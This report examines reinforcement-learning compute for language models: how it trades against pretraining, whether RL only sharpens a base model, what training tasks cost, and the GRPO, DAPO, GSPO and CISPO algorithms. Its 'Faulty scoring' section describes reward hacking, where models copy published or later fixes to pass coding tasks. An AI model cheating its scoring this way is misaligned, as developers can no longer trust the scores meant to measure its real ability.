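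xAI's chart put RL level with pretraining for Grok 4, which is more than either figure recommends. Either xAI overspent, or its RL was better than Ord's slopes imply, or it wanted skills that pretraining can't teach at any price. The simple model leaves out that last possibility, and it also leaves out the savings when a better-trained model needs fewer tokens to answer each user.

Once a developer reaches the best ratio of RL to pretraining compute, it should scale the two together. With Ord's slopes, each tenfold increase in total compute then brings a third more improvement than pretraining alone would. RL is still worth doing, but developers can no longer scale it tenfold while adding almost nothing to total compute.

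### Progress since GPT-5

Ord expected that increasing RL compute a further 10 or 100 times would bring perhaps "another jump or two" in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. He thought cheap RL scaling would then end, but he didn't predict that progress would stop, since developers could still pay for models to think longer.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart:

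| Model | Date | Index score | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Each rate compares only two models, so the rates are rough. In Epoch AI's trend, the best available score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Either way, the index shows no slowdown in the year after GPT-5.

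The index has also risen more since GPT-5 than Ord's estimates would explain. He estimates that OpenAI multiplied RL compute by ten from o1 to o3 and perhaps by ten again from o3 to GPT-5. The index rose by about 8 points over those two steps, so each tenfold increase averaged at most about 4 points, even if RL caused the entire gain. At that rate, the 17 points gained since GPT-5 would require about four more tenfold increases.

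OpenAI probably couldn't have increased its RL compute by four factors of ten. Suppose GPT-5's RL compute was a tenth of its pretraining compute, OpenAI's total training compute then grew for 13 months at the frontier's usual rate of fourfold a year, and all of the growth went to RL. RL compute would have grown about 39-fold, or 1.6 factors of ten, which is worth about 6 points at Ord's slope. If RL had started at 1% of pretraining compute instead, it would have grown about 350-fold, worth about 10 points. Unless OpenAI's compute grew much faster than this, something besides more RL at Ord's slope must have contributed.

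Several explanations remain. OpenAI may have found RL recipes or training tasks with a steeper slope, as Epoch AI expected. It may have gone back to improving pretraining, as its perplexity measurements since GPT-5.3 suggest. The newer models may also score higher partly because they write more tokens, since the index doesn't compare models at equal output length. Ord could be wrong about RL in the first case and right in the other two.

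Outsiders can't separate these explanations while OpenAI keeps its training mix secret. A useful test would need two models with the same pretraining, published RL compute for both, and scores at the same number of tokens. Cursor's Composer 1 and 1.5 come closest, since they share a base model, but Cursor hasn't published their RL compute.

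## What does reinforcement learning need besides its own compute?

RL starts with an existing model and trains it on tasks that someone has to write and a program can score. If the base model is weak or good tasks run out, extra RL compute adds little.

### A strong base model

Outsiders can't tell from released models how pretraining affects RL, because the leading companies change both between versions and publish neither amount. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, got around this by training small models on chess, where they could afford to vary the two stages together. Their models read and wrote only chess moves, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Training followed the usual order:

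1. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The researchers trained ten sizes of model, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on up to about 52 billion tokens.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to write out several possible continuations of a game and then choose one, which is the chess version of a chain of thought.
3. In RL, the models attempted puzzles that each have one correct line of play. A model earned 1 for playing the whole line correctly and 0 for any mistake.

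Shen and colleagues ran RL on four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, starting from versions with different amounts of pretraining. From these 36 runs they fitted a joint law for the share of puzzles a model solves on its first try:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

C is RL compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and T is the number of pretraining tokens. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human games it hasn't seen. The term f(L) is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it rises as L falls. The term g is the slope, which rises with the logarithm of T and, more weakly, with the logarithm of N.

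Better pretraining therefore raises a model's score after the same amount of RL and also increases its gain from further RL. In the fitted law, ten times as many pretraining tokens add a little under two points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A model that would have gained 5 points per tenfold increase would gain nearly 7, so a hundredfold increase in RL compute would add nearly 14 points instead of 10, on top of a higher starting score.

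Pretraining loss and the score after RL are very closely linked. Their rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amounts of RL and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The slope is harder to predict. When the researchers left out one run and predicted it from the model's size and token count, the typical error was about two points. When they left out every run of the 680-million-weight model and predicted those from the smaller models, the error was nearly five points.

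Shen and colleagues don't claim that the gains are unlimited, although a straight line has no ceiling. Most of their runs were too short for the gains to level off. The smallest model's runs were long enough to fit an S-shaped curve, whose ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for better-pretrained versions. This is consistent with Llama 4 Scout passing ScaleRL's 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute.

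### How much of the budget should go to RL?

Shen and colleagues then used the law to search for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, starting RL early never made up for weak pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from about 20% of FLOP to about 28%, and the best model size rose from 50 million weights to 680 million. Additional pretraining helped less and less as the loss approached its floor, while RL's slope kept rising. The predicted score hardly changes if a developer misses the best split by a few percentage points.

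These shares are close to the quarter that Ord's slopes imply, but the match may be a coincidence because the two calculations have little in common. The shares also measure FLOP rather than chip time. If chips run at 25% of peak speed in pretraining and 10% in RL, as assumed earlier, then RL with 28% of the FLOP takes about half of the GPU-hours. xAI's even split for Grok 4 would look less excessive if its chart measured GPU-hours.

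A smaller test in mathematics showed the same pattern. The researchers pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights, mostly on mathematical text, and saved 14 versions with between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. They then ran RL on about 25,000 problems. Versions with a lower loss scored higher after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. The test supports the direction of the law, but because it used only one model size, it provides little evidence about how to split compute between pretraining and RL for language models.

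The rise from 20% to 28% can't be reliably extrapolated to models as large as a leading company's. The largest budget in the fitted frontier was 10²¹ FLOP, but the largest training runs have used more than 10²⁶, over 100,000 times as much. Chess also has exact scoring, a tiny vocabulary and no need for knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues warn that their numbers aren't predictions for language models and that the trend in the best share may change at larger scale.

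### Does RL only sharpen what the base model can do?

How much compute to devote to RL depends partly on what RL does to a model. Some researchers argue that it only sharpens the model, making it much more likely to produce solutions that the base model already finds occasionally. Others argue that it can also lead a model to solutions the base model would never have found.

The usual test is to compare the two models over many attempts. Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, that is 2% for one attempt and 99% for 256. Here is an invented case with two problems:

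| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After RL, the model does far better on a single attempt, but it can now solve only one of the two problems. If RL had taught it something new, pass@256 should have risen too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models beat their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. They tested models of 7 billion to 32 billion weights on mathematics, code and problems with images. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. In a training run of their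 own, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A model given 256 attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the school-level problems it rarely solved. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one sound solution. The results for code were similar, and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

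Smaller tests gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports on 29 school-level problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights failed before RL and solved after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) extends the comparison to tasks in which a model takes many actions, and reports a loss even after RL on a single subject.

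### Evidence that RL can find new solutions

RL gets no signal from a problem that the model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better scoring rule could get around this. They used puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution in pretraining.

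On one type of puzzle, a model with 4 billion weights failed in all 128 attempts at every test problem, and ordinary pass-or-fail RL did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, which moved the model slightly away from total failure. After they returned to pass-or-fail scoring, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps. Then its score jumped, and it eventually solved all the test problems.

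On a harder type of puzzle, the model solved nothing, even when it received partial credit. Practising first on easier puzzles worked only if they resembled the harder ones. Practice at matching colour patterns led to success, but practice at comparing numbers, which was about as hard, didn't.

*KARL* (2026) reports a gain on information-search tasks. After three rounds of RL, the model's best score from two attempts beat the base model's best from 16. But 16 attempts are too few to settle the dispute, because the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

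Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined RL with a little help from a stronger model. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran RL. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by half a point on average, while the combined method raised it by 9.8 points. Part of that gain came from the stronger model, so the result doesn't show that RL found the new solutions by itself.

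The chess study helps explain why the evidence conflicts. Shen and colleagues could see the probability a model gave to each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but sometimes made the model more certain of a wrong move. These two effects roughly cancelled over many attempts. RL raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for the larger models.

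A move with a 4% probability isn't strictly new, since the model would have played it about once in 25 attempts. Most of what RL adds in these studies is probably of this kind. The *Manufactoria* result is the clearest exception, and it needed a scoring rule that rewarded partial progress.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes that what RL needs depends on the base model. If the model has all the component skills but rarely combines them, RL can teach the combination. If the model lacks a component, it needs more supervised training or further pretraining on suitable material before RL can help.

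### What each answer means for compute

If RL only makes a model more reliable on problems its base model can already sometimes solve, then once the model solves those problems consistently, further compute should go to pretraining a better base model. *What Broke & Why* reports cancelling a planned long RL run for this reason, but cautions that it had tested only one recipe on 30 problems.

If RL can find new solutions, a developer can keep improving one base model for longer, and spending on RL and well-designed tasks can partly replace pretraining. The evidence that RL can find new solutions is mixed, so it makes sense for the developer to test the base model first. In the chess results, RL was the better use of compute for raising the score on one attempt, but more pretraining was often better for raising the score over 16 attempts.

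Sharpening is still valuable. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average for each success, and those attempts are of no use to a customer who can't tell which answer is right. If RL raises the success rate to 90%, one attempt is usually enough.

### Tasks a developer can check and repeat

An environment is the setting in which a model works on tasks, together with the rule for scoring them. For a coding task, it might be a copy of a software project with a bug, plus the tests that a correct fix must pass. A spreadsheet task needs a working imitation of a spreadsheet program.

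In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. For example, a developer can give a thousand agents their own copies of a software project and compare what they do. It is easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but the task isn't grindable because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying to buy the same item.

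Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at using websites and desktop programs than at coding. He also mentions that models see less good visual data in pretraining and that video quickly fills a model's context window. Developers get around the problem by building copies of popular websites and programs. He expects faster progress once models can write accurate copies themselves.

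A copy doesn't help with tasks such as building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Their outcomes take months or years, and nobody can replay the same events with one decision changed. RL improves a model by comparing attempts, so a task that happens only once gives the model very little to learn from. Patel concludes that models will need to learn from far fewer examples before they can master such work.

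### What tasks cost

Barber and Denain collected prices for Epoch AI's newsletter by interviewing 18 people at environment suppliers, leading laboratories and newer AI companies. The replica price comes from Kourabi and Patel.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Good replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 (one interviewee) |
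| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost only $6 million.

The compute used to train on a task usually costs more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 of RL compute on each task. A $500 task with a faulty scoring rule can therefore waste nearly five times its price in compute. Mechanize has an interest in persuading customers that expensive tasks are worth buying. Its figure also can't apply to simple mathematics problems, since ScaleRL's longest run used about 100,000 GPU-hours on 53,000 problems, or around two GPU-hours each.

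Total spending on tasks is small next to spending on chips. A September 2025 report cited by Barber and Denain said Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while projections put OpenAI's research compute for 2026 at around $19 billion. The main obstacle isn't money but producing more tasks without losing quality, which several interviewees described as the hard part. Suppliers can find experts, but they struggle to manage them, check their work and make sure the experts don't hand the job to a language model.

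### Faulty scoring

RL reinforces whatever scores well, including cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In coding tasks, for example, a model may search for a published solution or copy a programmer's eventual fix from the project's later history. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task.

Even rare cheating is dangerous because RL reinforces a success most strongly when the other attempts fail. If that success was a cheat, the model soon cheats often, and its training score rises while its ability doesn't. One founder said that making a scoring rule robust takes "many many iterations". Interviewees still ranked cheating as the top problem, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

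Tasks must also have the right difficulty. Interviewees wanted a model to pass at least 2 to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%. A useful set includes tasks of varying difficulty, because those that are too hard at first may become learnable after some training. If the model never passes a task, the developer has to check that it can be solved, for instance by having a second person solve it without seeing the answer.

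### Do the skills carry over to other tasks?

A developer needs more tasks when fewer skills carry over from one kind of task to another. Tan and colleagues saw little transfer from mathematics, and a founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

Sun and colleagues measured transfer more precisely. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as a rotating container or added gravity. They then tested it on problems that differed from the training set in controlled ways:

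| Test problems | Share solved after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| New kind of motion, such as a path that repeats exactly | Near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before RL, so RL did teach it to combine skills. But the researchers think code makes this unusually easy, because a programmer can join two working pieces. Their earlier study of mathematics found much weaker transfer to combined problems. The last row suggests that RL on one kind of problem doesn't teach a model to invent a different method.

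According to Patel, the laboratories hope to solve this through breadth, by training models on millions of tasks in thousands of environments until they develop general skills, such as working for weeks despite errors and unclear instructions. He regards whether this will work as an open question. He cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short texts may do worse on long ones as a possible sign of the limits, but says he may be reading too much into it.

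### When tasks, rather than chips, set the limit

A set of tasks can absorb only so much RL compute:

useful attempts = tasks × times through the set × attempts each time

A developer with $100 million for RL would need about 6 million problems like ScaleRL's. This estimate assumes that the developer makes 16 attempts at each problem per pass, as in ScaleRL, and can go through the set 25 times before overfitting, the highest number that Tan and colleagues found harmless. ScaleRL's 53,000 problems would then allow about 21 million attempts, four times as many as in R1-Zero's whole run. At R1-Zero's fifty attempts per GPU-hour and $2 an hour, they would cost about $850,000. The estimate is rough because overfitting may start at a different point for a larger model.

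Longer tasks use more compute. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of compute per task, $100 million would cover about 42,000 tasks. Buying those tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $8 million to $83 million. A developer with $1 million for compute would need only about 400 tasks. A shortage of tasks is therefore mostly a problem for developers with large RL budgets or those entering a subject where few tasks exist.

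A shortage of suitable tasks limits training when the model solves nearly all of the available tasks or almost none of them, or when more training raises its score on the training tasks but not on new ones. A shortage of chips limits training when the developer still has sound, unused tasks that the model solves some of the time. Cursor seems to have had such tasks left when it said that a lack of compute was holding back its training. Barber and Denain point out that companies like Cursor can build tasks from their own users' data, which most environment suppliers can't.

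More compute can also make more of a limited supply of tasks usable. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, 16 attempts give a 28% chance of at least one success to learn from, and 128 attempts give a 92% chance. Tasks that are too hard for a developer with few chips can therefore be useful to one with many. Better pretraining has a similar effect, since it raises the pass rate before RL begins. Neither helps if the scoring rule is wrong. Many of the people who told Barber and Denain that quality is the bottleneck sell environments for a living, which gives them some reason to stress it.

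## How much compute do Chinese laboratories' algorithms save, and did scarcity produce them?

A developer with good tasks but few chips can try to make its model learn more from each attempt. Since early 2024, Chinese laboratories have published several RL algorithms that change how training turns scores into weight updates. Two of them matched an earlier method in half the training steps, according to their developers. Steps are a loose measure of compute, though, and an outside test found smaller savings. The published record only weakly supports the popular explanation that export controls forced Chinese engineers to economise, partly because unrestricted laboratories use similar methods or keep theirs secret.

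### PPO, the starting point

Most of these algorithms modify Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO as a general RL method, and developers later applied it to language models. PPO trains two models at once. One writes attempts, and the other, called the value model, reads each attempt token by token and predicts its score. Training makes tokens more likely if they led to a better score than predicted and less likely if they led to a worse one. Researchers call the gap between the actual and predicted scores the advantage. If the first model nearly always solves a problem, the predicted score is high, so one more success changes little.

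PPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can push the model. The weights change while training works through the batch, so the model drifts away from the copy that wrote the attempts. For each token, the procedure computes a ratio and multiplies the token's advantage by it:

ratio = probability under the current weights / probability under the copy that wrote the attempt

Clipping, with the usual limit of 0.2, stops counting a token in a good attempt once its ratio passes 1.2 and a token in a bad attempt once its ratio falls below 0.8.

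In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers point out that the value model is typically about as large as the model it assists, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the score arrives only at the end of an attempt, and the value model must be trained to estimate from that one number how promising each earlier token was.

### GRPO replaces the value model with an average

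DeepSeek's answer, in the same paper, was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method it later used for R1. This is the scoring step described earlier, in which the average score of a problem's attempts does the job of the value model's prediction:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, G is the number of attempts at the problem, std is the standard deviation of their scores, and Aᵢ is the advantage that every token in attempt i receives. Suppose the model makes four attempts and three are correct. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43 = +0.58, and the wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.43 = −1.73. The table gives the other cases.

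| Correct attempts out of 4 | Average score | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | none |

In the last row the formula divides zero by zero, so developers add a tiny number to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero.

PPO keeps three copies of the model in memory: the one in training, an older reference copy used to penalize it for drifting too far, and the value model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO needs only the first two. Many later recipes also drop the penalty, so they don't need the reference copy either. For a model as large as DeepSeek's, removing one copy saves about 1.3 terabytes of memory at two bytes per weight.

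The saving in computation is smaller. Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs to generate attempts and 16 to update the weights. A value model of the same size would need roughly another 16, so dropping it saves about 16 of 96 GPUs, or a sixth.

GRPO also has a drawback, because an average of a few attempts is a noisy estimate. If the model solves a problem half the time, four attempts all come out the same one time in eight, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts, this happens about once in 33,000 times. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that developers typically need at least 64 attempts per problem to match PPO's stability, so GRPO saves memory but requires more generation. DeepSeek used 64 attempts in its first GRPO experiments but only 16 for R1, so 64 is not a firm minimum.

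Value models may also be worth the compute they use. Khatri and colleagues report that other researchers brought the value model back in a method called VAPO, which did better than both GRPO and its successor DAPO on long chains of thought. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, then used VAPO to train large reasoning models.

### DAPO fixes what GRPO does badly on long attempts

In early 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results with GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model. They reached only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. In *DAPO* (2025), they complain that OpenAI and DeepSeek had both withheld key details, and they publish their own method, code and data. DAPO makes four main changes to GRPO:

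- **A higher upper limit on the ratio, 1.28 instead of 1.2.** Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% before it stopped counting. A token at 90% could rise all the way to 100%, because the limit would not apply until 108%. GRPO therefore reinforced habits freely and held back rare ideas, and the model's attempts at a problem became nearly identical.
- **Resampling.** Problems on which all 16 attempts succeed or all fail contribute nothing, so DAPO discards them and draws more until the batch is full.
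- **Equal weight for every token.** GRPO gives every attempt equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. Long attempts full of gibberish went almost unpunished.
- **A gradual penalty for length.** A sound attempt that runs out of room looks like a failure, which confuses training. DAPO's penalty grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the cut-off of 20,480.

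The researchers added their fixes one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring attempts that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + resampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

Each row builds on the one above, so adding the fixes in a different order might change the gain measured for each. The finished method scored 3 points above DeepSeek's run, or about one of AIME 2024's 30 problems. The more important claim is that it needed half as many training steps.

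Halving the number of training steps may not halve the compute, because resampling makes the model generate attempts that training then discards. ByteDance's researchers argue that the slowest attempts in a batch largely determine how long generation takes, so a few extra attempts add little time. But in Khatri and colleagues' system, a GPU that happened to draw many useless problems kept the others waiting, so they instead used a larger batch and dropped the useless problems.

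### GSPO weighs the whole attempt

Alibaba's Qwen team changed the unit of correction. GRPO and DAPO compute a separate ratio for every token, although the score belongs to the whole attempt, and over thousands of tokens these ratios become erratic. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses one number per attempt, the geometric mean of its token ratios. *HISPO* (2026) writes it as

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T)

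where ρ₁ to ρ_T are the ratios of the attempt's T tokens. The exponent matters. If every token in a 10,000-token attempt becomes 1% more probable, the plain product is about 10⁴³, which is useless as a weight, while the geometric mean is 1.01. Unusual tokens barely move it. If one token becomes five times as probable and the rest stay the same, s rises to only 1.00016. GSPO therefore needs very tight limits, a few thousandths on either side of 1 in Khatri and colleagues' tests.

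GSPO is designed to prevent training runs from failing, especially with mixture-of-experts models. A failed run wastes all the compute used since its last good checkpoint. GSPO does not reduce the compute needed for each training step.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that giving every token the same factor hides which tokens mattered, and that tight limits can slow learning. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model that kept the limit on s but removed s as a weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit may come from ignoring attempts that have drifted too far rather than from weighting attempts more accurately.

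### CISPO and the cost of MiniMax-M1

The Shanghai company MiniMax ran into a related problem while building its reasoning model M1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), GRPO failed to produce long reasoning, and the researchers traced this to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark where a chain of thought changes direction. The base model gave them low probabilities, so their ratios rose sharply after the first update on each batch. Clipping then removed them from the rest of the 16 updates MiniMax made per batch.

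MiniMax's method, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), caps a token's ratio instead of discarding the token. The table shows the weight of a token in a successful attempt under each rule, before multiplying by the advantage. It uses a cap of 5, which Khatri and colleagues tested.

| Rule | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.25 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, limit 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
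| DAPO, limit 1.28 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO as DeepSeek set it for R1, limit 11 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 3 | 8 |
| CISPO, cap 5 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 3 | 5 |

DeepSeek had found the same problem and dealt with it by changing the clip setting. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a setting of 10 for R1's first RL stage, and reports that a low setting cuts out many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable. CISPO's cap is a neater solution, since it keeps the rare tokens and still limits how much each one can affect training.

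MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that ByteDance had used. CISPO beat both at the same number of steps and matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many. If this halving and the one reported for DAPO were both real savings in compute, together they would amount to a fourfold saving between January and June 2025. But both results are based on step counts, one base model and one small test, and MiniMax was evaluating its own method.

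M1 has 456 billion weights, about 46 billion of them active for each token. MiniMax says that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and would cost $534,700 to rent. If the GPUs ran day and night, that is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, so MiniMax used two and a half times as much RL compute as DeepSeek, despite its newer algorithm.

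| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | MiniMax-M1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 56.0% |

We can learn little about the algorithms from this comparison, because the two companies started from different base models and used different tasks. The price also excludes the continued pretraining MiniMax did before RL, which used another 7.5 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain its whole base model.

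Some of M1's efficiency comes from its design. In ordinary attention, each new token draws on every token before it, so the total compute for attention grows with the square of an attempt's length. M1 mostly uses lightning attention, whose compute grows in proportion to length, with one ordinary attention layer after every seven lightning layers. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs about a quarter of R1's FLOP to write 100,000 tokens. The advantage shrinks for shorter attempts, and R1-Zero's averaged only about 9,000 tokens by the end of training. Lightning attention therefore helps mainly when developers train on much longer attempts, as MiniMax did when it raised the limit from 40,000 tokens to 80,000.

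Two smaller fixes also saved compute. MiniMax stopped any attempt in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself. The mismatch between generating and training software described earlier had also kept M1's score from rising at all. Computing the last layer in a more precise number format raised the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities from about 0.9 to about 0.99. The same fix raised the ceiling of Khatri and colleagues' baseline from 0.52 to 0.61.

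### An outside comparison

Khatri and colleagues compared the main published recipes on the same 8-billion-weight model and the same mathematics problems. They fitted the S-shaped curve described earlier to each run, then continued training to check the curve's forecast. All the recipes except Magistral, from the French company Mistral, came from Chinese laboratories.

| Recipe | Loss function | How generation and training interact | Result |
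|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO, limit 1.2 | Take turns | Unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours |
| DAPO | DAPO, limit 1.26 | Take turns | Below ScaleRL |
| Magistral | Much like DAPO | Run continuously | Below ScaleRL |
| MiniMax | CISPO, precise last layer | Take turns | Stable and predictable, below ScaleRL |
| ScaleRL | CISPO, precise last layer | Run continuously | Highest ceiling, 0.61 |

The comparison is probably unfair to DeepSeek, because the test ran its recipe with a limit of 1.2, while DeepSeek used 11 for R1. But the instability came from attempts that hit the length limit, so the higher setting might not have prevented it. Khatri and colleagues also left out DAPO's resampling but gave DAPO a larger batch, which they think was, if anything, an advantage. A test on one small model could not reveal differences that depend on model size or design, such as M1's lightning attention.

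When the researchers changed only the loss function, GSPO and CISPO both reached a clearly higher performance ceiling than DAPO. CISPO finished slightly ahead of GSPO and was easier to use, since caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same result. GSPO was similarly insensitive to the exact setting of its limit once the researchers had found the right scale, but several of its runs collapsed midway. With the small model, they could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. With the larger Llama 4 Scout, GSPO kept collapsing, even though stability on mixture-of-experts models was one of its main selling points. The researchers found no error in their own code but couldn't rule one out.

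In the finished ScaleRL recipe, DAPO differed from CISPO only in being slower. The fitted steepness, B, was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. If the two curves had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the possible gain and about 36% more to reach 99%. These savings from CISPO are much smaller than the twofold saving MiniMax reported, probably because ScaleRL's other parts had already fixed some of the weaknesses that CISPO fixes.

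The saving therefore depends on the starting point. A team with a poorly tuned GRPO setup might need several times less compute after adopting these methods, or might reach scores it could not have reached with its old setup and any amount of compute. A team with a good recipe would save perhaps a seventh to a quarter of its compute through the choice of loss function.

### The argument that scarcity produced the algorithms

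Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published nine days after R1's release, argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. On this view, American companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use them carefully. Chinese engineers know they can't win by using more of the best chips, so they look for efficient methods. If China later makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the methods.

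The companies' statements show that they cared about cost. DeepSeek's researchers present GRPO as a way to avoid the memory and computation a value model needs, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes GRPO's purpose as simplifying PPO and using fewer resources. MiniMax advertises a rental cost of "just $534,700". But developers in any country could sensibly say the same things, because they all pay for their chips.

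Brookings also bases its case on the paper DeepSeek posted in late December 2024, evidently the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which is mainly about building a base model. The report discusses GRPO only briefly, and DeepSeek says there that it had already used the method for its previous model, V2. Scarce chips may well have led DeepSeek to make pretraining more efficient, but that doesn't show that they also led to the RL methods.

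Showing that export controls caused these algorithms would require evidence on timing, what the same laboratories would have done with more chips, and whether laboratories with plenty of chips worked differently.

### Timing

The United States began restricting chip exports to China in 2022. Chinese laboratories published GRPO in February 2024, DAPO in March 2025, CISPO in June 2025 and GSPO in July 2025. This timing is consistent with scarcity having produced the algorithms, but also with other explanations.

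Nearly all published work on training language models by RL to reason at length postdates the export controls, wherever its authors work. The value model became a burden worth removing only once developers had applied PPO to language models, and DAPO, GSPO and CISPO address problems that appear in long chains of thought, which became common only after o1. Some of the ideas are also much older than the controls. Khatri and colleagues describe CISPO as the basic RL update combined with truncated importance sampling, which caps a ratio. They trace that technique to a 2008 statistics paper.

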